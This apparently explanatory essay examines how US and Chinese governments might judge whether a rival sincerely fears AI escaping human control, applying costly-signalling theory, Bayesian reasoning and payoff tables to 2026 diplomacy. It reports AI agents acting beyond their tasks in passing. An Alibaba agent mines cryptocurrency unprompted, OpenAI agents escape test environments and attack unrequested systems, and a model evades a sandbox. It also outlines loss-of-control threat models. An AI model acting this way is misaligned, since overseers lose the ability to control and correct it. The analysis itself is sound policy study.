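# Judging whether a rival government sincerely believes AI could escape human control

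## What the question is and why governments ask it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments compete over it openly. Leaders on both sides also say that people must stay in control of the technology, or at least of its most dangerous uses. A government that hears this from its rival has to judge whether the rival's leaders privately fear losing control of AI, and whether they fear it strongly enough to affect their choices. That judgement helps it decide whether it is safe to slow down and what sort of agreement is worth signing. Most published assessments are Western ones of China, though Chinese officials have to make the same judgement about the United States.

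The diplomacy of late 2026 gave both governments many statements to interpret. Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July that AI should always remain under human control, and said much the same at the White House on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Before the White House meeting, Donald Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). What Xi then asked for sounded rather different from the position Trump had attributed to China. The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) counted among useful steps while reporting no major breakthrough.

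Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he also said in the interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to AI chips that week. These agreements, as reported, don't oblige either country to hold back any model or data centre. Each government has heard the other express concern but doesn't know what the other would give up to act on it.

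### What loss of control means

Loss of control here means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Both conditions must hold. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an article on the run-up to the September summit, mentions a coding agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency without being told to. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision.) The agent was acting outside human direction, but unless Alibaba's engineers could not shut it off, the incident was an accident and a warning rather than a loss of control.

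People often confuse AI escaping human control with other dangers. In misuse, the system obeys the person directing it, as when a terrorist gets a model's help with a pathogen. In an accident, the system fails, perhaps lethally, but its operators can still switch it off and repair it. A cyberattack with AI tools is normally misuse by hackers. Harmful content is harmful material that a model produces, such as fraud or slander. Loss of political control means that a ruling party loses control over what citizens read and say, which can happen even when AI does exactly what its users ask.

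Distinguishing fear of losing control of AI from other worries about it matters a great deal in reading China. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI security in which he accused "hostile forces" of spreading political rumours with AI-generated content. He also warned that advanced American models threatened China's critical information infrastructure, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported. Both are serious worries, but neither requires an AI system to escape human control, so they are not evidence that Chen fears such an escape. A Chinese internet regulator issued a much more relevant warning the same month, about "extreme loss of control", after OpenAI disclosed that thousands of its agents had got out of their testing environment.

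Even the narrow concept has several parts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, keep it apart from terrorism and from rivalry between states, and then describe three routes to it:

- Control can erode, as companies and armies hand over one decision after another until nobody can take the systems out again without collapse.
- Somebody can deliberately let loose a capable agent that has no safeguards.
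- Developers can lose their grip on what the authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next, faster than people can follow.

A government might dread the third and hardly think about the first. (The second begins as misuse, so the borders are not perfectly clean.)

Chinese usage is looser still. The most careful treatment is an entry by the military-law scholar Li Qiang in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Li found no established definition of loss of control (*shikong*) for AI in the Chinese literature, and so wrote one. Under this definition, an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate in accordance with the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively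 oversee and intervene in its operation. Because either condition is enough, the concept is much broader than the one above. It covers Alibaba's cryptocurrency miner and, read literally, any malfunctioning chatbot.

Li's heading also covers the risk that extremists will learn from a model how to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, because the Chinese framework behind the entry describes this as losing control over the *knowledge*. English speakers would simply call it misuse. But the framework also provides Li's prime example, which fully matches what Western pessimists fear: an AI system makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humanity for control.

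Li then borrows two tests from international law for deciding when a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires that the state organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as finance or equip it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. The two tests can give opposite answers when applied to an AI agent. Alibaba had set its agent to work and was supplying it with everything it needed, which looks like overall control, but nobody had ordered the mining, which suggests there was no effective control.

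The glossary grew out of an attempt to deal with this problem. In February 2025, CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, held a round of their Track 2 dialogue in Munich (Track 2 talks bring together experts or former officials who do not formally represent their governments). According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides put forward 20 terms about AI risk and exchanged definitions of nine. Western writers lack an agreed definition of loss of control too. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody has an actionable one, and propose a scale of degrees instead. A Chinese official who warns of *shikong* may mean anything from a faulty product to human extinction, and a listener can only tell which from the context.

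### Why sincerity matters

Suppose the United States and China both stop training models above some level of capability, each saying it fears that the next step might be uncontrollable. If both are afraid, the arrangement largely sustains itself, since neither wants to take that step. If only one is afraid, the other gains by cheating, and the frightened side loses its lead while remaining exposed to whatever the other builds. A government can also make the opposite mistake. If it wrongly concludes that a frightened rival is lying, it will race against a country that would have been glad to stop.

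A state that can reliably inspect its rival's data centres has less need to know what its rival's leaders think. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such inspection exists. In criticising proposals for a moratorium, they argue that without means of verification, each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on with its own. A government that cannot check its rival's conduct has to rely on a judgement about what the rival believes.

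Their own proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is meant to work without trust. It is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state racing for a decisive lead in AI threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would let that state dominate the others. On this reasoning, rivals will sabotage the project before it is finished. They would start with espionage, then move to covert tampering with training runs or chips, then to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, and as a last resort to missiles or wider hostilities. Because large data centres are hard to hide and harder to protect, the great powers are, in this view, already in this situation, and a state that understands it will not try to gain such a lead. The proposal is for governments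 to stabilise the standoff with agreed escalation ladders, data centres far from cities, and some openness about what happens inside them.

Fear of domination is reason enough for a government to sabotage a rival's AI project, even if it doesn't sincerely fear losing control of AI. But that motive applies only to projects that might win. A careless project in a country too far behind to dominate anyone could still produce a system that nobody can stop, and a rival would attack it only if the rival's leaders believed in that danger. The victim's response to an attack also depends on whether it thinks the fear is sincere. If Chinese engineers disabled an American training run and their government explained that the run had been unsafe, American officials who believed the explanation might treat the attack as a grim kind of enforcement, while those who thought it was a pretence would respond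 as they would to a rival trying to catch up by force.

Most of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. American companies keep most of theirs closed, so customers can use them but cannot download them. Chinese companies have relied more on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes under the older label "open-source". A developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall an open-weight one, because the copies are on other people's machines. This matters for the second half of the definition of loss of control. It is also somewhat urgent, because in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment) that the British AI Security Institute had put it in.

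### Four hypotheses about a government that voices the fear

When a government says that AI might escape human control, one of four things may be true.

1. It believes this, and gives the danger priority over competing aims.
2. It believes this, but ranks other aims higher, such as keeping up with a rival or growing the economy.
3. It professes a fear that it does not hold.
4. It has no settled view. Its leaders have not thought the matter through, or disagree, or change their minds with the news.

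The first two also cover a government that believes and keeps quiet about it.

The Chinese and American governments each have some reason to suspect the other of using AI risk as a pretext. Chinese officials worry that American talk of safety is meant to preserve a technological lead. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a global slowdown and in the same essay for continued limits on chip sales to China, the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook". Inquirer's opinion essay *AI's greatest risk* offers a commercial version of the suspicion, arguing that American emphasis on existential risk presents the country's technology giants as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Public agreement about the risk does little to settle such doubts because it is so easy to express.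 Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, describes officials and scientists from China, the United States and Europe nodding gravely in Shanghai as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told them that AI might threaten human survival.

The fourth hypothesis gets less attention than it deserves, perhaps because analysts tend to assume that governments have policies. Trump is the obvious candidate. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) suggests that he was dismissive in September 2026. On 19 November he was rejecting global rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), collects these last remarks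 and adds that the Chinese record of the meeting is short and gives little more detail. A Chinese analyst could build a case for any of the four hypotheses from those two months, but the fourth probably fits best.

### Belief, priority and willingness to cooperate

The second hypothesis is the hardest to tell from the third, since in both cases the government talks about danger and keeps building. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government rates the harm from losing control at 100 and the harm from a rival's dominance at 40. It thinks the rival has a 50% chance of achieving dominance if it holds back alone, so the expected harm of holding back is 0.5 × 40 = 20. Assume that racing removes this danger but brings a probability *p* of losing control. The expected harm of racing is then 100 × *p*, and the government will race whenever it puts *p* below 20%. A government that sincerely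 believes the chance of catastrophe is 15% will therefore race, and from outside it will look the same as one that puts the chance at zero.

Now offer it an agreement that it trusts, one that cuts the rival's chance of dominance to 10%. Holding back costs 4, racing still costs 15, and the government stops. Its belief has not changed and neither have its priorities; what changed is what it expects of the other side. A government that was only pretending would take the same offer and look for a way round it. (The sum leaves out the chance that the *rival's* AI escapes, which one side's restraint does nothing to remove. Including it makes lonely restraint look even worse.)

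Belief, priority and willingness to cooperate are separate, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others. On priority, Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials with such different tolerances for risk could agree on every fact about AI and still act in opposite ways.

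A government's willingness to cooperate on AI depends on more than how dangerous it thinks AI is. An article at China-US Focus describes a common Chinese view that, under such deep distrust, the risks of institutional cooperation on sensitive technology outweigh its benefits. Someone can hold that view and still be terrified of AI. American officials are wary of Track 2 meetings because they allege that China sends spies to them, a concern unrelated to how dangerous they think AI is. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two governments went more than two years after May 2024 without official talks on AI, but that gap is weak evidence of what either government believed in the meantime. In the past, Chinese officials often asked for looser controls on chip exports as a condition of talking about AI at all. An adviser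 to the Chinese government now suggests they may drop the demand, because Chinese laboratories have released a run of impressive models since April 2026. If they do, China will have become more willing to talk for reasons other than greater fear of AI.

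## How a word or an act can reveal a belief

American and Chinese officials cannot observe what the other side's leaders privately think, so they have to infer it from speeches, rules, budgets and research programmes. Political scientists have argued since the Cold War about how to make such inferences, mostly to judge whether a state that threatens war means it. Much of what they worked out, but not all, also applies to judging whether a government fears AI.

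### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis adapted an idea from Erving Goffman, a sociologist who studied how people manage the impression they make on others. Jervis divided the evidence states give off into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act meant to convey a message, and a deceiver could send it too. An index is behaviour that observers think has a real connection to the belief, which makes it hard to manipulate. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, describes indices as behaviour that either would take too much sacrifice to fake or is too much a part of what the actor is.

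A minister who tells a summit that people must stay in control of AI is sending a signal. If the same government secretly keeps its best model off its own military networks, a foreign analyst who finds out has something closer to an index, because the government wasn't trying to convey anything.

Closer, but an index is only as good as the observer's theory of what causes what. Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), gives the example of social unrest. An analyst who believes that leaders start foreign adventures to distract an angry public will read riots in a rival's cities as a warning, and a fairly trustworthy one, since the rival is unlikely to stage them. A colleague who rejects the theory will learn nothing from the same riots. AI is a bad case in this respect. Nobody has a record of governments that were known to fear losing control of AI, with notes on how they behaved,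 so any index of that fear rests on a guess about what frightened leaders would do. (The model kept off military networks might just be unreliable.)

Jervis also warned that an index loses its value once the observed state knows that others are watching for it. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, quotes two remarks about bomb shelters that show how this can happen. Carl Spaatz, a US Air Force chief of staff, argued that Soviet shelter-building could be among the most significant indicators of Soviet intentions. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that civil defence could be enormously important in a crisis to a state that wanted to make a demonstration. A Soviet planner who had read both men could have built shelters where the Americans would see them, to influence how they judged Soviet intentions.

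Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, describes the same problem among AI companies and calls it gamification. Once people know what role a signal plays in a system of rewards, the signal can stop being evidence of what it used to show. Suppose American analysts announce that they judge Chinese concern by counting Chinese papers on AI safety. A ministry in Beijing that wants to look concerned can then ask universities for more papers. So evidence from before anyone was looking, or from places where a government didn't expect foreigners to look, deserves more weight than the same evidence produced for an audience.

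### Four ways for a signal to cost something

Governments mostly offer one another signals, so later researchers asked what makes a signal believable. Their main answer was that it should be costly, meaning that a government without the belief would lose too much by sending it. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces an early version of this idea to Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands.

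Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader who *ties hands* does something that will hurt them later only if they fail to follow through. The usual example is a public promise that voters will punish the leader for breaking. A leader who *sinks costs* spends money at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops, and cannot recover it whatever happens next.

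Quek noticed that these two differ in two respects at once. One is timing, since the sender pays either now or later. The other is whether the bill depends on what the sender goes on to do. That makes four combinations, and the literature had names for only two of them. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, applied all four to AI:

- **Sunk costs** fall now, regardless of later conduct. CSET's examples include large investments in facilities for testing AI systems.
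- **Contingent costs**, which Fearon called tied hands, fall later and only on a sender who backs down. A government might publicly commit itself to testing its models. The promise is free until the government breaks it, and even then somebody has to notice and care.
- **Installment costs** fall later, regardless of conduct. A government could take on the continuing expense of accounting for how data centres use their AI chips.
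- **Reducible costs** fall now, but the sender can win some of the money back by following through. CSET suggests investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can better understand. That investment should pay off for a government that really does mean to supervise its systems closely.

Real acts usually mix several kinds of cost. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which Jervis thought could have been a bluff. But Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Quek classes this as a reducible cost, because preparing hospitals makes a war less costly to fight. The report reached Nikita Khrushchev just before he decided to write the letter proposing a peaceful settlement.

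Quek then tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one kind of cost and one price, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. The participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

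| Kind of cost | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Contingent (tied hands) | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, a low cost did not make the threat more credible than a free one. Average credibility fell slightly, but the drops could have been due to chance. A high sunk or contingent cost did raise belief in the threat. A high installment cost produced no statistically significant gain over a free threat, perhaps because people discount future costs. Only reducible costs raised belief at both the low and high levels.

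However, the rows are not really comparable with one another. A threat at price 0 is the same threat whatever the kind of cost, yet it scored 4.45 in one wording and 3.11 in another, so the phrasing must have affected the scores considerably. Still, the pattern within the rows suggests that a token gesture, such as setting up a tiny AI safety office, may do nothing to convince others that a government is sincere.

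Applying these results to AI raises a more basic difficulty. Quek asked whether people expected X to *do* something, while the question here is what a government *believes*. Contingent and reducible costs work partly by changing what the sender will later want. A government that has publicly sworn to shut down any model that fails a safety test may keep its word to avoid humiliation, even if its leaders privately think the danger is nonsense. Outsiders could then rely on its promise but would learn very little from it about the government's fears.

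Sunk costs don't have this flaw, since they leave later incentives unchanged and can only work by revealing something about the sender. But in *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) concluded that sunk costs and installments are poorly suited to convincing adversaries of the United States that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They argue that an aggressive state gains even more from being trusted than a restrained one does, and will therefore incur these costs just as readily. They are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as assets placed in escrow that a state would forfeit by breaking its commitment, though they admit that the idea has little precedent and that a state might value dominance more than any deposit.

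Patell and Guest's argument concerns aggression, but it also applies to pretended fear of AI. A government that expects to win the race once its rival slows down has reason to spend a great deal of money to look frightened. They also point out that in the standard models a state's character stays fixed, while in practice leaders leave office and change their minds. An expensive act under one leader is therefore weak evidence of what the next one believes.

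### How far a piece of evidence should move an estimate

What an analyst really needs to know is how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is sincere than if it isn't, and cost is only a rough guide to that. The likelihood ratio measures it directly. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the belief is sincere, divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is not. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then takes a simple form:

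odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

An analyst starts at even odds (1 to 1, or 50%) that the leaders of a hypothetical government sincerely fear losing control of AI. The science minister then gives a conference speech about the danger. The analyst estimates that the probability of the speech is 0.9 if the government is frightened and 0.7 if it isn't, because nearly every government gives such speeches. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, so the speech raises the odds only slightly, to about 1.3 to 1, or 56%.

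Suppose that instead of giving a speech, the government halts a training run at its national champion, the company it is backing to lead the world. Few governments would go that far even if they were afraid, so the analyst puts the probability of a halt at 0.3 if the government is afraid and 0.05 if it is not. The ratio is 6, so even odds become 6 to 1, and the estimate that the government is afraid rises to about 86%.

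The halt is better evidence of fear than the speech because a government without that fear would very rarely order one. An analyst who asks only whether the evidence fits the belief will prefer the speech, since a frightened government is much more likely to give the speech (0.9) than to order the halt (0.3).

The same numbers also show what to make of things that don't happen. If the government never halts a run, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.95 and the estimate slips only to 42%, since most frightened governments wouldn't have halted one either. If it never gives the speech, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.3 and the estimate falls to 25%. So where everybody talks about the danger, a government's silence can be more informative than another speech. (This assumes that it has no special reason to keep quiet, and some governments do.)

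The analyst's starting estimate also matters. Someone who began at 10% would move to 40% after the halted run, and would still think the fear more likely absent than present. This person and the analyst at 86% agree on how strong the evidence is.

All these probabilities are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to the smallest of them. If an unfrightened government would halt the run with probability 0.15 rather than 0.05, the ratio drops from 6 to 2 and the estimate from 86% to 67%. The arithmetic is useful mainly because an analyst has to write that small number down, where a colleague can argue with it.

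### One act, several motives

People usually get the small number wrong because they forget how many motives a government has. A large sacrifice proves that a government wanted something, but not that it feared losing control of AI. The national champion's training run might have stopped because the power grid could not supply it, or because the company's founder had fallen out with the leadership.

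A government might adopt an expensive rule requiring a licence for every large model before release because it fears losing control of AI. It might also want the rule for censorship, or as industrial policy, to decide which companies prosper. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the wish for censorship alone would produce the rule 60% of the time, industrial policy alone 50% and fear alone 30%, each independently of the others.

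Without the fear, the rule fails to appear only if both other motives fail to produce it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the rule appears with probability 0.8. With the fear, the chance of no rule is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the rule appears with probability 0.86. The likelihood ratio is 0.86 / 0.8, or about 1.08, so seeing the rule raises an analyst's probability that the government has the fear from 50% to 52%.

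If a country with no interest in censorship or industrial policy adopted the same rule, we might allow a 5% chance that it would appear for some reason other than fear. With the fear, the rule's probability is 1 − (0.95 × 0.7) = 0.335. The ratio is 0.335 / 0.05 = 6.7, which raises the estimate to 87%. The rule is equally burdensome in both countries, and fear is equally likely to produce it, so the estimates differ only because the first country had more other motives for adopting it.

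Beijing has the same trouble judging Washington. American limits on chip exports cost American chipmakers sales, and an official could defend them as a way to keep dangerous technology out of careless hands. But a government that cared only about staying ahead would impose them too, so a Chinese analyst would be right to put the ratio close to 1.

Pointing to other motives is also an easy way to dismiss evidence one dislikes. Yarhi-Milo argues that officials who already distrust an adversary tend to attribute its reassuring acts to economic or domestic interests. Yoder, in *How credible are China's foreign policy signals?*, describes a similar split among people who study China: optimists dismiss uncooperative behaviour as unrepresentative, and pessimists dismiss cooperative behaviour as misrepresentation. An analyst can partly guard against this by giving each alternative motive a probability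 before deciding what the act shows.

The details of an act can also reveal more than the act as a whole. A censor has no use for a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer, and a ministry that wants its national champion to win has a strong reason to resist a rule that slows the company down. If the licensing rule includes such a test, or if the government applies the rule to the champion at real expense, that detail may have a high ratio even though the rule as a whole does not.

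### When free words still carry information

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that binds nobody. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues against the many scholars of international relations who have come close to giving all of it a ratio of exactly 1. The paper opens with a case from 1876.

Russia asked Germany that autumn what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered privately, and as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. Germany could have gone back on this answer without penalty, because no German voter heard it and the wording was too vague for anyone to hold Germany to it. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary, and one Russian diplomat recorded that his government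 had dropped the idea of war for that reason.

Trager's explanation is that a statement can be harmless to make but still provoke a damaging response. Both governments knew that even a veiled German threat might drive Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's great enemy. A Germany that didn't much care about Austria would not have run that risk. Since Germany made the threat anyway, Russia could infer that it did care.

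In game theory, such a statement still counts as costless. A signal is costly if the sender has to pay $100 to send it, but costless if sending it is free and the receiver responds by taking $100 from the sender. An honest sender loses the same amount either way, and a liar has the same reason to keep quiet. Trager also gives the example of a job applicant who claims many hours of flying experience. An employer would have little reason to believe the claim if it only brought a higher salary, but has some reason to believe it if the applicant will then have to fly the plane.

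Trager models this with one state that can threaten another, which can give way or prepare for war and perhaps attack. In his numerical example, the threatened state initially puts the chance that the other would fight over the issue at 14%. A threat raises that estimate to 31%, and the absence of one lowers it to zero. The threatened state backs down 66% of the time after a threat and never without one. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 for a threat that requires no sacrifice to make, more than twice the ratio for the conference speech.

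This only works under certain conditions:

- The listener must have some way of responding that would hurt the speaker. If it can only give in or refuse, every speaker makes the same threat and nobody learns anything.
- The speaker must not be too likely to get its way. If the listener will probably concede, even an unresolved state will take its chances with a threat.
- A sincere speaker must not have too much to lose by speaking. Trager suggests that Israel could not usefully have warned Iraq before it bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, because Iraq would most likely have readied its air defences instead of giving up the reactor.
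- Both sides must be unsure of the other's resolve, and the listener must treat the words as meaningful. The model always has a second solution in which the listener treats everything as babble.

A leader who tells an international conference that AI must always remain under human control gives only weak evidence of believing it could escape. No listener is likely to respond harmfully, so an insincere leader could easily say the same. A private warning might be better evidence. Suppose one government tells another that it considers the other's planned training run dangerous and is prepared to stop it. The other might disperse its data centres or strike first, and a government that was not really alarmed would hesitate to provoke that. But the warning would not show that the government feared losing control of AI, because a government that feared only its rival's dominance could give the same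 warning.

An analyst reading the record of a private admission has to ask how the speaker expected the listener to respond. Suppose a government tells its rival that it isn't sure it could shut down its own best AI system. If it expects the rival to slow down in response, it gains from saying this whether or not it is true, so the admission is weak evidence of sincere belief. But if it expects the rival to demand access for inspectors, or to press ahead while it hesitates, the admission is stronger evidence, because a government that was only pretending would have good reason to keep quiet.

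## Why a government might exaggerate or hide its fear

A government can gain from seeming more frightened of AI than it is, and sometimes from seeming less frightened. It may do both in the same month for different audiences.

### Reasons to sound more afraid

The most obvious motive is to slow down a leader. A state that is behind may hope to convince the leader's scientists, legislators and voters that the next models could be uncontrollable, so that they restrain their own companies while it catches up. China is in that position: Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts its best models several months or more behind the American ones. (There is a Cold War precedent of sorts in the Soviet Union's use of nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet.)

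A second motive for exaggerating is to get export controls eased. If both sides think AI is dangerous, cooperation becomes valuable, and a government can ask for chips in return for it. Chinese companies value chips highly. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. Liang also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. An opinion writer at Townhall (2026) reported that many officials on the Chinese side understood that AI was a shared threat, "even as they complained about export controls". The officials may have been using the threat to get chips, or the two concerns may have been separate. The tactic can also backfire, because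 an American who takes the danger seriously may see it as a reason to keep chips away from a rival.

Sounding worried also helps a government join the talks that set international rules on AI. Whoever writes those rules decides which models count as dangerous. A ban on releasing the weights of very capable models, for instance, would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. A government that dismisses the danger will have little say over such a ban. The *Global Times* article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, who warned that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing technological advantages. Officials who share that worry have reason to join the talks and express concern about AI escaping human control, whatever they privately believe.

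Winning over developing countries is a weaker motive for exaggeration. China presents itself as a champion of giving every country a voice in AI governance, and talk of a common danger supports that case. But many poorer countries want access to the technology at least as much as they want protection from it. When China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Jia Guide, addressed a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026, the remarks Chen reports were about sharing benefits and "bridging the AI divides". Such an audience gives Beijing a reason to mention risk but little reason to exaggerate the chance that AI will escape human control.

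The last motive is control over domestic companies, since a frightening technology justifies licences and inspections. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the state security minister, put threats to political, institutional and ideological security first among the six AI risks in the September essay. A minister with those priorities would welcome any argument for closer supervision. Still, the Communist Party hardly needs a pretext to give orders to a Chinese company. American officials may have more use for a declared danger, because companies can challenge them in court. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, over national security concerns that CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls undefined.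 A Chinese analyst could not tell from that order whether US officials feared losing control of AI, feared foreign hackers or wanted more control over Anthropic.

### What a proposal to slow down reveals

An example with invented payoffs shows when a call for restraint is evidence of fear. Two states are racing, and each assigns a payoff of 0 to both continuing the race and scores any change relative to that.

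If both states slow down, the lagging one has time to catch up, partly by studying models that the leader has already released. Suppose this is worth 2 to the lagging state, and the reduced danger is worth another 1 if it also fears losing control of AI. It then gains 2 without the fear and 3 with it, so it will call for a mutual slowdown whether or not it is afraid. Because the call is equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the leader can't use the call to judge whether the fear is sincere.

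A leading state that offers a binding mutual slowdown gives up part of its lead, a loss of 2. If it isn't afraid, it gets nothing in return and ends at −2. If it is afraid, the reduced danger is worth 3 to it and it ends at +1. (The reduced danger is worth more to the leader here because the leader will probably be the first to build something dangerous. Giving the laggard the same 3 would not change its behavior, since it would make the appeal anyway.) So a leader that makes this offer is probably afraid. Leaders miscalculate, though, so an unfrightened one might also make the offer and a frightened one might not. If the probability of an offer is 0.4 for a frightened leader and 0.04 for an unfrightened one, the offer is 10 times as likely to come from a leader that is afraid, and an analyst who began with a 50% chance that the leader was afraid would raise it to 91%.

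The leader can still bluff if it expects a refusal. If the offer brings it 0.5 in good publicity whatever the answer, and the laggard accepts with probability *q*, an unfrightened leader expects 0.5 − 2*q*, which is positive whenever *q* is below 25%. An offer the other side was never going to accept is therefore poor evidence of fear.

The terms matter even more. In this table the slowdown binds both states or only one of them:

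| Who must slow down | Laggard, afraid | Laggard, not afraid | Leader, afraid | Leader, not afraid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +3 | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| Only the leader | +5 | +4 | −1 | −4 |
| Only the laggard | −2 | −3 | +3 | +2 |

A slowdown that binds only the laggard helps the leader and hurts the laggard, whether or not either is afraid. So neither the leader's proposal nor the laggard's refusal shows whether that government is afraid. The same is true, with the roles reversed, when the slowdown binds only the leader.

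If nobody can check compliance, a leader that proposes a mutual slowdown but intends to cheat is really proposing the one-sided slowdown in the bottom row. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls the science of verification nascent. Until it matures, even a leader's offer of equal restraint will be weaker evidence than the 91% suggests.

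### Reasons to hide it

The table also shows why a frightened government might hide its fear. A lagging state that is afraid gains 3 from a mutual slowdown, so it would make concessions worth almost 3 to get one, such as letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. If the leading state thinks the lagging state is unafraid, it can't expect concessions worth more than 2, so admitting fear invites larger demands. It also lets a ruthless rival threaten to be careless, since a state that fears an accident anywhere has reason to make concessions in return for other states' caution.

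A government might also hide its fear to protect investment and keep its engineers. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, and that China's "AI Plus" initiative is meant to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Officials promoting these plans will not be eager to tell investors that the technology might become impossible to stop. They also need engineers to keep working on it. According to Leicht and Singer, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement by mid-September 2026 asking for tools to pace the development of automated AI research. If a government confirmed their worst fears, some of them might be unwilling to continue.

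Admitting fear would also bring pressure to stop developing AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an early October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. An American president who agreed that AI might escape control would have to explain to those voters why the work was continuing. Trump avoided that question in September by dismissing the warnings. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but foreign governments could quote a Chinese admission back at them after any accident with a Chinese model.

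A government that hides its fear should express more of it in internal instructions than in speeches, while one that exaggerates its fear should do so most in what it writes for foreigners. In September 2026 China issued a policy document, AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether AI could exceed human control. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, points out that the document was also published in English and was clearly aimed at Western readers. That is a reason to discount the warning somewhat, though much less than if the document had appeared only in English.

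### The argument over Amodei's essay

A real proposal to slow down and a hostile Chinese reply both appeared that same month. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for alarm. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

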